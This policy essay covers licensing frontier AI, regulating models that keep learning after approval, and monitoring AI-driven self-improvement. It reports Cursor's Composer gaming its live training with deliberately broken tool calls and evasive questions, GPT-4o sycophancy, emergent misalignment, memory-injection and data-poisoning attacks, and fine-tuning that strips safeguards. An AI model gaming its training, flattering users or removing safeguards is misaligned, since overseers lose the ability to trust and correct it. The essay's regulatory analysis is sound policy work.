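Smaller developers fear that licensing would protect the leaders. Nolan reports that they worry customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and Khan describes the tests and audits in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to enter the frontier. Delay is a greater danger to them than the fees and paperwork, which are small compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up that spends $100 million a month and has one product loses $300 million during a three-month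 review, while Google can rely on income from its other business.

Evidence from other licensed industries is mixed. After 2010 the number of new American banks fell to almost none. *Where Are All the New Banks?* (Adams and Gramlich, 2016) estimated that at least 75% of the fall would have happened regardless of regulation, mainly because low interest rates and weak demand made banking less profitable. Regulation, which many people blamed, could therefore explain up to a quarter of the fall. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the FDA waited 7.2 months longer for approval than the second. Uncertainty about what the application should contain seems to explain much of the gap. This suggests that a regulator could cheaply reduce such delays by publishing detailed guidance, which is a strong argument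 against an unpublished framework.

Delay also harms the public. Officials tend to be too cautious because they take the blame when a model they approved does damage, while hardly anyone notices the lost benefits of a model they held back. Amodei himself complains that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Most of that time goes to clinical trials, which have no equivalent for AI models, but even the FDA's standard ten-month review would be very long for a model that may be outdated in a year.

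A break-even calculation helps to decide how much delay is worthwhile. If the $50 billion benefit arrives evenly over a year, a three-month delay costs $12.5 billion. With $1 trillion at stake, that delay is worthwhile if the extra work reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 1.25 percentage points. Finding and repairing a serious weakness might achieve that, but more tests won't reduce the risk if nobody acts on the results, so a regulator should be able to name the change it expects from each extension.

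Licensing also gives companies and politicians more reason to influence the regulator. According to a Fudan University analysis, Anthropic's proposal also serves its commercial interests, since the company wants to reassure investors and strengthen its market position. That is probably true and does not make the proposal wrong, but lawmakers should not let any developer write the tests. The Center for American Progress worries more about political favouritism. It imagines a president who gives his own party's committee early access to a model and denies it to the other party, or who approves only products from companies his family has invested in. The report about Jassy, if accurate, shows a related danger. A competitor's complaint deserves more scrutiny than a private letter allows, and Amazon develops its own models even though it has invested in Anthropic.

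In the early nineteenth century, a business in the United States usually needed a special act of the state legislature to become a corporation, and legislators traded charters for favours. The states gradually replaced these acts with general laws that let anyone who met published conditions incorporate. An AI regulator will need to use more judgment than that, but it can apply the same tests to models of similar capability, publish its reasons and let rejected applicants appeal. One of the safeguards in Anthropic's framework would require this kind of equal treatment.

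Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are hard to license. The regulator can order a company to switch off an API, but it cannot recall a file from thousands of private computers. Users can also remove the safeguards by training the model a little further. Officials would therefore have to assess an open model as if it had no safeguards, and they could not reverse the release once they had approved it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill treats publication of the weights like any other release. The August framework leaves open models out, according to Axios, and expressly avoids restricting them after release. An exemption is defensible for models well below the frontier, because their release greatly benefits research and competition and gives attackers little help. It is harder to defend for a model as capable as Mythos, because the government would then review only a version that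 the company can still withdraw.

Nolan points out that the August exemption also covers the models that worry Washington most, the open releases of the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A licence could bind American companies that host those models, but it could not stop a laboratory in Hangzhou from publishing one or a criminal from downloading it. If a foreign model with the same abilities will appear in six months, refusing to license an American one delays the danger by six months at most. The delay helps if software companies use it to repair the flaws that the model can find, which was the purpose of giving Mythos 5 to the operators of critical infrastructure first. Otherwise, the country gives up six months of benefits and then faces the same danger from a model it cannot withdraw.

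## Systems that keep learning after approval

A licence for one exact version of a model would stop covering the product as soon as the developer changed a single weight. Developers change their models constantly, often for good reasons such as fixing a security flaw, and no regulator could repeat the full examination each time. How much of the old approval still applies depends on what the developer has changed.

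### Four kinds of change

Continuous weight updates are the hardest kind of learning for a regulator to deal with. The developer collects data from use, such as which suggestions people accept, and trains the model on it, perhaps several times a day. An approval of the original version shows what the model was like at the start and whether the developer had sensible rules about what it may learn from. Those rules can stay the same while the weights change, but the original test scores become a less reliable guide to the current model with every update.

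Under periodic retraining, the developer gathers data for weeks or months, then trains and releases a new version. Officials can examine that version before its release, and the previous version's results suggest where to look for trouble. But they can't assume those results still hold, even if the new training covered a narrow subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to programming, including answers saying that AI should enslave humans.

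On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the same model, GPT-4o, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts and impulses. The company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives one likely cause as a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in the usual tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

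A system with stored memory saves notes about a user or a task and reads them back later, without changing the model's weights. ChatGPT has done this with past conversations since April 2025. The approval still describes the model's underlying skills, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system treats a person whose notes have built up for a year, because the evaluators tested it with an empty memory or invented notes. Attackers can also exploit memory. Dong and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents*, planted harmful records in an agent's memory just by sending it ordinary-looking requests, and the records later misled the agent when it worked for somebody else. Officials cannot inspect millions of private memories, but they can test what the system can store and whether a stored note can override a safeguard.

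Giving an unchanged model new tools or instructions can matter as much as retraining it. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change in the surrounding code that had brought back old instructions, and said that the language model itself was unaffected. Such changes can also make a model more capable. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the improvements they studied, such as better prompts and access to tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. An approval still holds for a system with new tools if the evaluators tested the model with tools at least as good; otherwise, they tested something weaker than the current product.

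### How much frontier systems learn in use

The clearest published example of continuous learning comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. One of its models suggests the next edit as the programmer types, and in 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. According to Cursor's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025), the company released a version, recorded which suggestions people accepted, trained on the results and released the next version. It took up to two hours to release a version and collect the data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

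By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks, and could release an improved version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (2026) describes two ways the model gamed its training. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make a broken call when it was likely to fail the task. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be marked down for code it had not written. Cursor caught the second behaviour by monitoring how often the model edited code. Both tricks were harmless in a narrow product, but they emerged during live training even though the company was watching for such problems.

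As far as their developers have disclosed, the leading chatbots change mainly through separate releases, stored memory and new tools. One obstacle to continuous learning is that models forget earlier knowledge as they learn. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues taught a model new facts by ordinary training, and its score on an older set of general questions fell by 89%. When they updated only a small, selected part of a special memory layer, the score fell by 11%. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues report that a model can learn several skills one after another without losing the earlier ones if it learns from its own answers. Both teams used models far below the frontier, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work on the largest ones. If they do work, continuous learning could spread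 faster than Congress passes laws, so a statute written now should cover it.

### The FDA's change-control plans

Medical device regulators have already faced this problem. Software that reads scans usually improves when its maker retrains it on more scans, but a significant change used to require another application to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency suggested approving changes in advance in a 2019 white paper, and Congress put the idea into law in 2022, according to MedPath. The provision, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, did not need regulations to take effect, as slides from the FDA point out, so manufacturers could submit their plans for changes immediately.

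The agency calls such a document a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and recommends three parts:

- A description of the planned modifications. Each should be specific enough to test, and the maker should state whether the software will update automatically or by hand, according to Healthcare Dive.
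- A modification protocol, which covers how the maker will handle data, retrain the software, evaluate its performance and release the update.
- An impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol keeps the risks down.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the device application. The maker can then carry out each covered change without a new application, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr.

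Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, had such a plan almost three years before the statute. The software shows a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. In a study by Narang and colleagues (2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients, and experts judged the pictures good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle in 98.8% of patients. A plan for such software might allow the maker to retrain it for a new ultrasound machine. The protocol would set the number of scans needed, require the maker to keep test scans separate from training scans, and set a pass mark close to the original result. If the retrained version fell below that mark, the maker could not release it under the plan.

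A plan covers only the changes it describes, and it cannot cover a change to the device's intended use. Caption's maker, for example, could not use a plan for heart scans to start looking for liver tumours. Manufacturers often win clearance by showing that a device is equivalent to one already on the market. Section 515C of the statute allows that comparison only with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan, so a series of small changes can't gradually lower the standard for later devices.

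Only a small share of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list, which passed 1,200 entries in 2025, have these plans so far. The record is too short to show whether devices with plans do better or worse over many years of updates.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documents. Article 15 also requires these systems to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become data for later training. None of these duties applies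 yet.

Unlike under the American device rules, the provider carries out the assessment itself for most high-risk systems outside regulated products. It therefore writes the list of permitted changes and also decides that the list is adequate, and officials might see it only in a later investigation. This is quicker than official review, but a provider could describe its planned changes so broadly that almost nothing would count as substantial.

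The Act treats general-purpose models differently, and its rules for them are in force. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run starts, including training after release, as part of the same model's life. An update therefore does not create a new model with new duties, but the existing duties continue. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice have also promised to revise a model's safety report if they have reason to think the report's conclusions no longer hold, and generally every six months for their most capable models.

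Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that used 10²³ FLOP every week would take almost two years to reach that limit, and would reach it only if the weekly amounts were counted together.

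The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the modification changes the model's safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, largely removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The Commission uses its compute test to decide who has to write the documents, and the test usefully spares thousands of small companies that adapt models for customer service from doing so. It was never meant to detect dangerous changes, and a regulator should not use it for that.

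### What counts as a modification in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts later training towards its compute threshold, so a model can cross the threshold while people are using it. A model that started at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations and used another 10²³ in each weekly update would become a frontier model in the eleventh week.

A developer must publish a new report before or when it deploys a frontier model that is "new or includes a substantial modification". The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples, which do not include retraining, are a new fine-tuning option for customers, the release of weights and a new feature.

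| Change | Would the developer have to publish a new report? |
|---|---|
| Continuous weight updates | Unclear; each update may be too small to make the model "new", and the way the developer deploys it stays the same |
| Periodic retraining | Probably, if the developer releases the result as a new model; unclear if it keeps the old name |
| Stored memory | When the developer adds the feature, if that calls for a risk assessment; probably not as the memory fills |
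| New tools or instructions | For a significant new tool that calls for a risk assessment, yes; for a change of instructions, unclear |

A government lawyer could argue that weight updates are covered, because the compute rule lists "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that the first two are substantial modifications too. The developer's lawyer would answer that Congress's definition of "substantial modification" concerns deployment. The developer's argument is stronger, because the drafters knew how to describe a change in weights and did so elsewhere in the bill. For example, an emergency order against a model would automatically extend to versions made by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, pruning or merging.

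Very large developers would face a second check, because their independent verification organization must report when an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. The bill lists "material changes to a frontier model" as one possible reason, which would include new weights. But the verifier may not learn of a change, because the bill does not require the developer to tell it about every update. Smaller frontier developers would have no such verifier.

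Much would depend on the criteria for a substantial modification, which the Under Secretary would have to set by regulation within 180 days of enactment. These could treat replacing the weights behind a public service as a change in how the developer deploys a model. They could also require developers to add up all changes since the last report, so that no developer could avoid the rule by splitting a large change into many small ones. A court might find that this stretches the definition too far. The other half of the question depends on the word "new", which the instruction to write criteria does not mention.

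A safer option is to rely on the safety frameworks, in which large developers would have to describe how they decide whether a model includes a substantial modification. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for that description, which could include testing every new set of weights. Still, Congress could settle the matter simply by defining a substantial modification as a significant change in a model's weights or in how the developer deploys it.

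The bill's sponsors, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, have since split, at least for now. Trahan has published a revised version that Obernolte is not formally sponsoring, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's competing bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The same gap would do more harm there, because a licence that automatically extended to new weights would give official approval to a model no official has seen, whereas a missing report leaves the public with old information.

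### Where the comparison with medical devices fails

A change-control plan works for heart scans because the device has one intended use. The maker can list the ways an update might hurt a patient, and cardiologists can say whether a picture is good enough. There is no such list for a general-purpose model, because the same model can write wedding speeches and look for flaws in banking software, and an update meant to improve the speeches might also affect how it checks the software. In the insecure-code experiment, for example, a reviewer who knew only the purpose of the training would have had no reason to test what the model said about humans.

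The evidence for AI models is also weaker than for medical software. A maker of software that reads heart scans can compare its readings of a thousand scans with what doctors later found, but there is no collection of known cases for testing the risk of losing control over a model. Models also face people who deliberately try to defeat them, which isn't a problem in reading heart scans. People who want help with a cyberattack will try a new version on the day it comes out.

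A plan for a general-purpose model therefore has to limit the change itself. It can name the data the developer may use, cap the compute, forbid new tools and set ceilings on scores for dangerous skills. These limits are cruder than an intended use, and a model could stay within all of them and still become more dangerous in a way nobody thought to measure. A regulator should accept such a plan for only a few months at a time, whereas a plan for an ultrasound program might safely run for years.

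### Two errors in repeated testing

A developer that updates its model every week will probably test it every week, and repeated testing introduces errors that a single test does not.

Suppose each weekly test has a 5% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

The test would produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If each alarm suspended the product, the developer would lose several releases a year to chance, and its staff would soon distrust the alarm. To reduce the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, the weekly rate must fall to about 0.1%. That makes the test less sensitive, so the developer would need about two and a half times as many test questions to catch a real decline of a given size with 80% reliability.

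Testing twice is often cheaper. If the model fails, the developer runs a second, independent test with new questions and suspends the update only if the model fails again. The chance of failing both tests by accident is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or about 12% for at least one such double failure over a year. A first failure then requires only some extra computing. For the gravest dangers, the regulator may prefer to accept more false alarms, because holding back an update for two days does little harm.

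The other error lets real declines through. Imagine a model that refuses 98% of dangerous requests. The plan tolerates a loss of one percentage point, and each update costs half a point. If the developer compares every version with the one before it, all of the first 20 updates pass:

20 × 0.5 = 10 points.

The model now refuses 88% of dangerous requests and complies with six times as many as at the start, though nobody broke a rule. If every update is compared with the approved version, the total loss reaches 1.5 points at the third update, and the test fails.

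The fixed baseline also makes gradual decline easier to detect. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone moves a score of 98% by about 0.4 points up or down, so a half-point loss from one week to the next is hard to distinguish from chance. Once these losses add up to several points below the baseline, they are easy to see.

Fixed test questions leak into training data, or developers gradually tune their models to them. New questions solve this problem but may be harder, so the new scores can't be compared with the old one. The developer should therefore keep the approved version, so that it and the current version can both answer the new questions each time the regulator renews them.

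### A workable procedure

The regulator can first require a developer whose assistant learns from its users to separate learning from release. One copy of the model learns continuously in a closed environment while the public uses a frozen copy. Every week, the developer tests the learning copy and releases it if it passes. This turns continuous learning into frequent retraining, which officials know how to handle. Users wait a few days for improvements. Cursor already produces separate versions on a five-hour cycle, so the method requires nothing technically unusual.

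The log entry for each version records the fingerprint of the weights, the date, the sources of the new training data, the compute used, the test results and the name of the person who approved the release. It also records the system's instructions, tools and memory settings, since a log of weights alone would not have shown the cause of the Grok incident. The developer stores the weights of every released version. Each version of a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, so a year of weekly versions needs about 104 terabytes, a trivial expense for the developer.

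The approved plan then sets limits on how the system may change. For this assistant, it might allow training on users' ratings and corrected answers, using up to 1% of the original training compute before the next review, but forbid new tools that act on outside systems. The figures would be partly guesswork at first. Limits on data need particular care because users can poison what the model learns from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 planted documents were enough to install a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. The developer should therefore screen new data and limit how much any one account can contribute.

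Before release, the developer tests the new version on both the fixed and the renewed questions, and its scores must stay within the set tolerance of the approved version's scores. Tests for dangerous skills need a maximum score as well as a minimum, because an update that makes the model much better at breaking into computers is a problem even if every score rises. The developer then releases the version to perhaps 1% of users for a day and watches for problems the tests were not designed to catch, such as a sudden change in how often the model refuses, asks questions or calls a tool. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed its scored tests, so the log should also include human testers' doubts, and someone should have to answer them in writing before the release.

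If something goes wrong, the developer rolls the system back to the last good version. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o across ChatGPT, which was tolerable when the fault was flattery but would be far too slow for an agent that breaks into servers. A rollback plan should set a time limit and require a rehearsal. It should also cover memory, because a restored model may repeat the faults if it reads notes written by the faulty one. The developer may need to keep two older versions ready, in case the more recent one has a security hole that the update was meant to close. Rollback cannot recall an email that an agent has sent or data it has copied, so systems with wide permissions need stricter tests before release.

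Some customers may have their own versions of a system, trained on their own data. A company with 50,000 such versions can't give each one the full examination. The regulator could approve the training process and then test a random sample, plus any version whose behaviour in use looks unusual.

The developer would need a new approval if it wanted to leave the permitted range, if a score for a dangerous skill crossed its ceiling, or if it added a tool that lets the model act on other people's systems. It should also need one after a serious incident, and after a fixed period, since many small permitted changes can add up to something the tests have missed. While officials decide, the last version within the approved range can stay on the market, unless it caused the incident. A slow decision then holds back only the improvement, so it does less damage than it would to a company waiting to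 release its first product.

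## Oversight of AI that builds its successors, and of AGI

Tests before release do not cover a model that the developer never releases. A company can use its best model for months to write training code, run experiments and look for better methods, while the public sees only the later models this work produces. When AI systems do much of the research that produces more capable AI systems, engineers call the process recursive self-improvement.

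METR, the non-profit that tests models, studied how AI was speeding up development inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the faster progress METR found to unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one of them in July, another in August or September and a third in September or October. A law that required a report only at release would not yet have required one for any of them. Released models also understate the pace. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

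A model can do harm even if the company keeps it in-house. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. Someone who took control of such an agent could subtly influence later models, which the public would then use.

Existing and proposed laws only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. The preamble to the EU's AI Act exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, unless these are essential to a product for others or affect people's rights. A model that writes the training code for the next ChatGPT may well be essential to a product, but the wording leaves room for argument. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers internal use in its safety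 frameworks, outside assessments and quarterly summaries, but these all concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines by deaths, injuries and property damage. A developer could honestly report that it saw no such risk without telling officials that its models had doubled the pace of its research.

### The two bills

The *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, deals only with this subject. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it at the end of August. PolicyRisk lists it as H.R. 10180 with the status "introduced". Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

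The bill would have NIST track trends in what AI systems can do, including how well they conduct AI research on their own. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Under the bill, NIST could sign an agreement to test a frontier model before deployment only if the tests covered the model's ability to do AI research autonomously and the developer had to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to build the model. NIST could ask for any metric the developer already keeps, an estimate of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate.

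MeriTalk reports that Harrigan's office stressed that participation would remain voluntary. A developer that disliked the questions could refuse to sign an agreement. NIST would then also lose the chance to test the model for cyber and biological dangers, because the bill forbids a narrower agreement. It would be better to let NIST sign the narrower agreement and disclose publicly that the developer had refused the rest.

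The questions also arise only when a model is evaluated before deployment, so a company might never have to answer them about a model it keeps in-house. NIST might learn about that model only when the company submitted a successor the model had helped to build. Because the bill defines no common measure, two companies' figures might not be comparable. Even so, the bill would improve on the current situation at little cost. Sarma and colleagues find no systematic reporting on how much research AI does, how much computing goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas.

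Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would go further. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that it adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, which they describe as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". If the final text used those words, it could miss most of the ways AI now contributes to AI research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people, so a company could double its pace that way without having to disclose it. The revision lacks Representative Jay Obernolte's backing and little time remains in this Congress, so it is mainly a proposal for the next one.

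### What the companies measure

A law that imposes duties on self-improving AI has to define when those duties start. AI companies disagree about what counts as self-improvement. Some count any contribution by AI to improving a model, while others count only AI that does the whole job autonomously, according to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). The companies have published several figures that a legislator might be tempted to use.

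| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Research led by AI | 26% of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026; under 1% in February | Work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision |
| Code | 8 times as much per day at Anthropic in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024 | Code that contributors merged into the company's software |
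| Staff opinion | About 12 times as productive at Anthropic in October 2026 | Employees' own estimates, in informal polls, of the effect of the best internal model |
| Pace of progress | 1.9 times Anthropic's pace before October 2025 | METR's estimate from the company's index of benchmark scores |
| Milestone | OpenAI's "research intern", announced in September 2026 | A system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction |

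The share of research led by AI is the easiest figure to understand and perhaps the easiest to manipulate. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them. If managers split each of the other 74 tasks in two, AI leads 26 of 174, or 15%, although nobody works differently. The company could weight tasks by hours or importance, but somebody would have to judge those. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings for its index, published in September.

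More code does not mean equally more research. METR (2026) used standard economic models in July to estimate what Anthropic's eightfold increase implied for a researcher's output. In one of them, if coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, output grows with the square root of the amount of code:

8^½ ≈ 2.8.

This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the result falls to 2. Whether the result crosses a threshold of 2.5 would therefore depend on how wordy the model's code is.

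The length of the tasks that AI can complete alone is a better measure of the model itself. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. An outsider can repeat this test, and the company's bookkeeping doesn't affect the result. But a 50% success rate may be too low for some work and still be enough for research, where a company can run ten attempts and keep the best. Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of skilled labour. If three people each had to complete 100 month-long tasks, the work would take 25 person-years.

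How much AI speeds up progress is the measure closest to what lawmakers worry about, but it is also the hardest to establish. In September Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "around twice" the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and the 95% confidence interval for the benchmark index alone ran from 1.5 to 2.8. If a legal duty started at 2, the company and the regulator could both cite this study in court, because the plausible figures fall on both sides of that threshold.

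Even an exact measure of the pace would not show how much of the change AI had caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with considerable uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. The pace without AI would be 1.18, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.18). But a lawyer who added the 0.72 to the old pace would get 1.72, and only that figure would cross a threshold of 1.7.

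Other causes are hard to rule out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, a new kind that works through a problem before answering. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI, raises another possibility in a personal essay, Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. The companies have greatly increased the computing they spend on running models rather than training them, and much AI research depends on it. This doesn't refute METR, because running more AI researchers is one way AI speeds up research, but it does mean that part of the gain came from money and chips and might stop when they run out.

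### Why the company should not hold the stopwatch

A company has reasons to overstate or understate such a number. Investors like to hear that AI is speeding up the research, but a high figure might bring a legal duty to slow down. Anthropic had both incentives in the autumn of 2026, when it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

METR's reviews suggest that self-assessment has not worked well so far. Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It later compared the public version of Anthropic's August report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly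 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Honest employees can also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR experiment published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging their own speed. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic admitted in its share-sale documents that it had not always recognised significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise it in time in the future. If that happened, a duty that starts when the company notices the acceleration would start too late.

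METR's November study shows that an outsider with access can do better. Its researchers saw scores for unreleased models, computing figures and spending on agents, and interviewed about 15 key employees. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies. But Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. It could also redact anything in the published report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give competitors "a road map". That is a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy.

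For an independent measurement, the regulator would first need to fix a definition and a baseline in advance, so that the company cannot choose a flattering starting year. The examiners would then need the records of every large model, released or not. They could also run experiments inside the company that randomly assign whether a team may use AI for a given task. METR (2026) found that developers in this kind of experiment held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the results probably understated its effect. A regulator could reduce this problem by drawing tasks from the company's ordinary work list before anyone knew which ones would be done without AI. The company would lose some working time, so such experiments should stay small.

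Lawmakers could also base the duty on what an AI system may do without a person's approval. This is easier to observe than speed, because nobody can observe how fast the company would have moved without AI. Computer logs show who started an experiment, who changed the training code and who approved the change, so auditors can count approvals. They would still have to check whether people review changes properly before approving them, since an engineer who approves 500 changes in an eight-hour day spends less than a minute on each.

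### Three definitions and one awkward system

Several American texts use the terms AGI or superintelligence instead. A hypothetical system helps to compare them. It designs experiments, trains a better successor and writes up the results without help, but does ordinary office work badly. It double-books meetings, loses track of invoices and cannot handle customer complaints.

| Text | Status | Definition | Would it cover this system? |
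|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Introduced in September 2025 | Superintelligence works autonomously for long periods, matches people across most domains or tasks, and could improve itself in ways that escape human control | Probably not, since it must do all three |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Proposed | Superintelligence can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or is capable enough to dominate humans | Unclear |
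| Defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 | In force | AGI is a subject for a steering committee to study | The committee could study it |

The system does not meet the second part of the Hawley-Blumenthal definition, because office work makes up a large share of human tasks. The government's lawyer could point out that the bill also covers AI that people can "easily" modify to meet the definition, and a system that builds better successors might qualify. The answer has little practical effect for now, because the bill's testing programme selects systems by training compute.

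The definition matters in the Sanders-Casar bill because systems that meet it would be permanently banned. The summary quoted by WLRN does not specify whether a system must match people at everything, at most things or at one thing. Under the strictest reading, a brilliant research system that handled invoices worse than people do would escape the ban. If one skill were enough, the ban would cover a chess program. The second half of the definition mentions the ability to overthrow or undermine the US government. A brilliant research system might have that ability, but it would be hard to test safely. Crowell & Moring list the ability to speed up AI research as one of the criteria. If that were enough on its own, METR's findings suggest that the ban would already cover Anthropic's current models.

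*The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* (Toh, 2025) describes the defence law's committee as a group of senior national security officials who are to set policy on AGI, a task that needs no exact definition of the term.

An AI system that can do AI research but fails the usual test for AGI is arguably a more urgent concern for a regulator than one that can do most office jobs but no research, because it could quickly produce stronger models. A legal duty covering self-improving AI should therefore refer directly to the ability to do AI research and leave AGI out of the definition.

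### Monitor, permit, prohibit or own

Whitesides and Harrigan want the government to watch and measure. OpenAI took a similar position in its June blueprint. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, it asks CAISI to "treat RSI [recursive self-improvement] as an urgent priority" and keep policymakers informed of progress towards it. In February, Ball argued for monitoring alone in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He wrote that the effects were too uncertain for good rules, and he doubted that policymakers could yet design them. By November he supported embedded evaluators, incident disclosures and safety audits.

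Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objects that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. The pace of development strengthens this objection. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models within about four months, so a quarterly report could describe a model that the company had already replaced. Supporters of monitoring can correctly reply that every stricter policy needs the same measurements first, but this supports monitoring only as a first step.

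*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes that the government specify in advance the thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. A stricter version would require permission at each threshold. For example, a company might need only to report that AI assists its researchers, but need outside evaluators on site before agents could change training code without approval, and a permit before AI could design and train a successor on its own. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which has long required firms to name a supervisor for each automated system.

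Fist and colleagues are unsure that slowing down would do more good than harm. They worry that a badly designed regulator could concentrate power in a few companies, and that rules could put cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage. Given these worries, a permit requirement is easiest to defend at the last threshold. Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design and build its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, UA.News reports, so requiring a permit for that step would restrict the company little today. Ball also supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. Permits at the lower thresholds would be much more disruptive, because AI already does a large part of the daily work.

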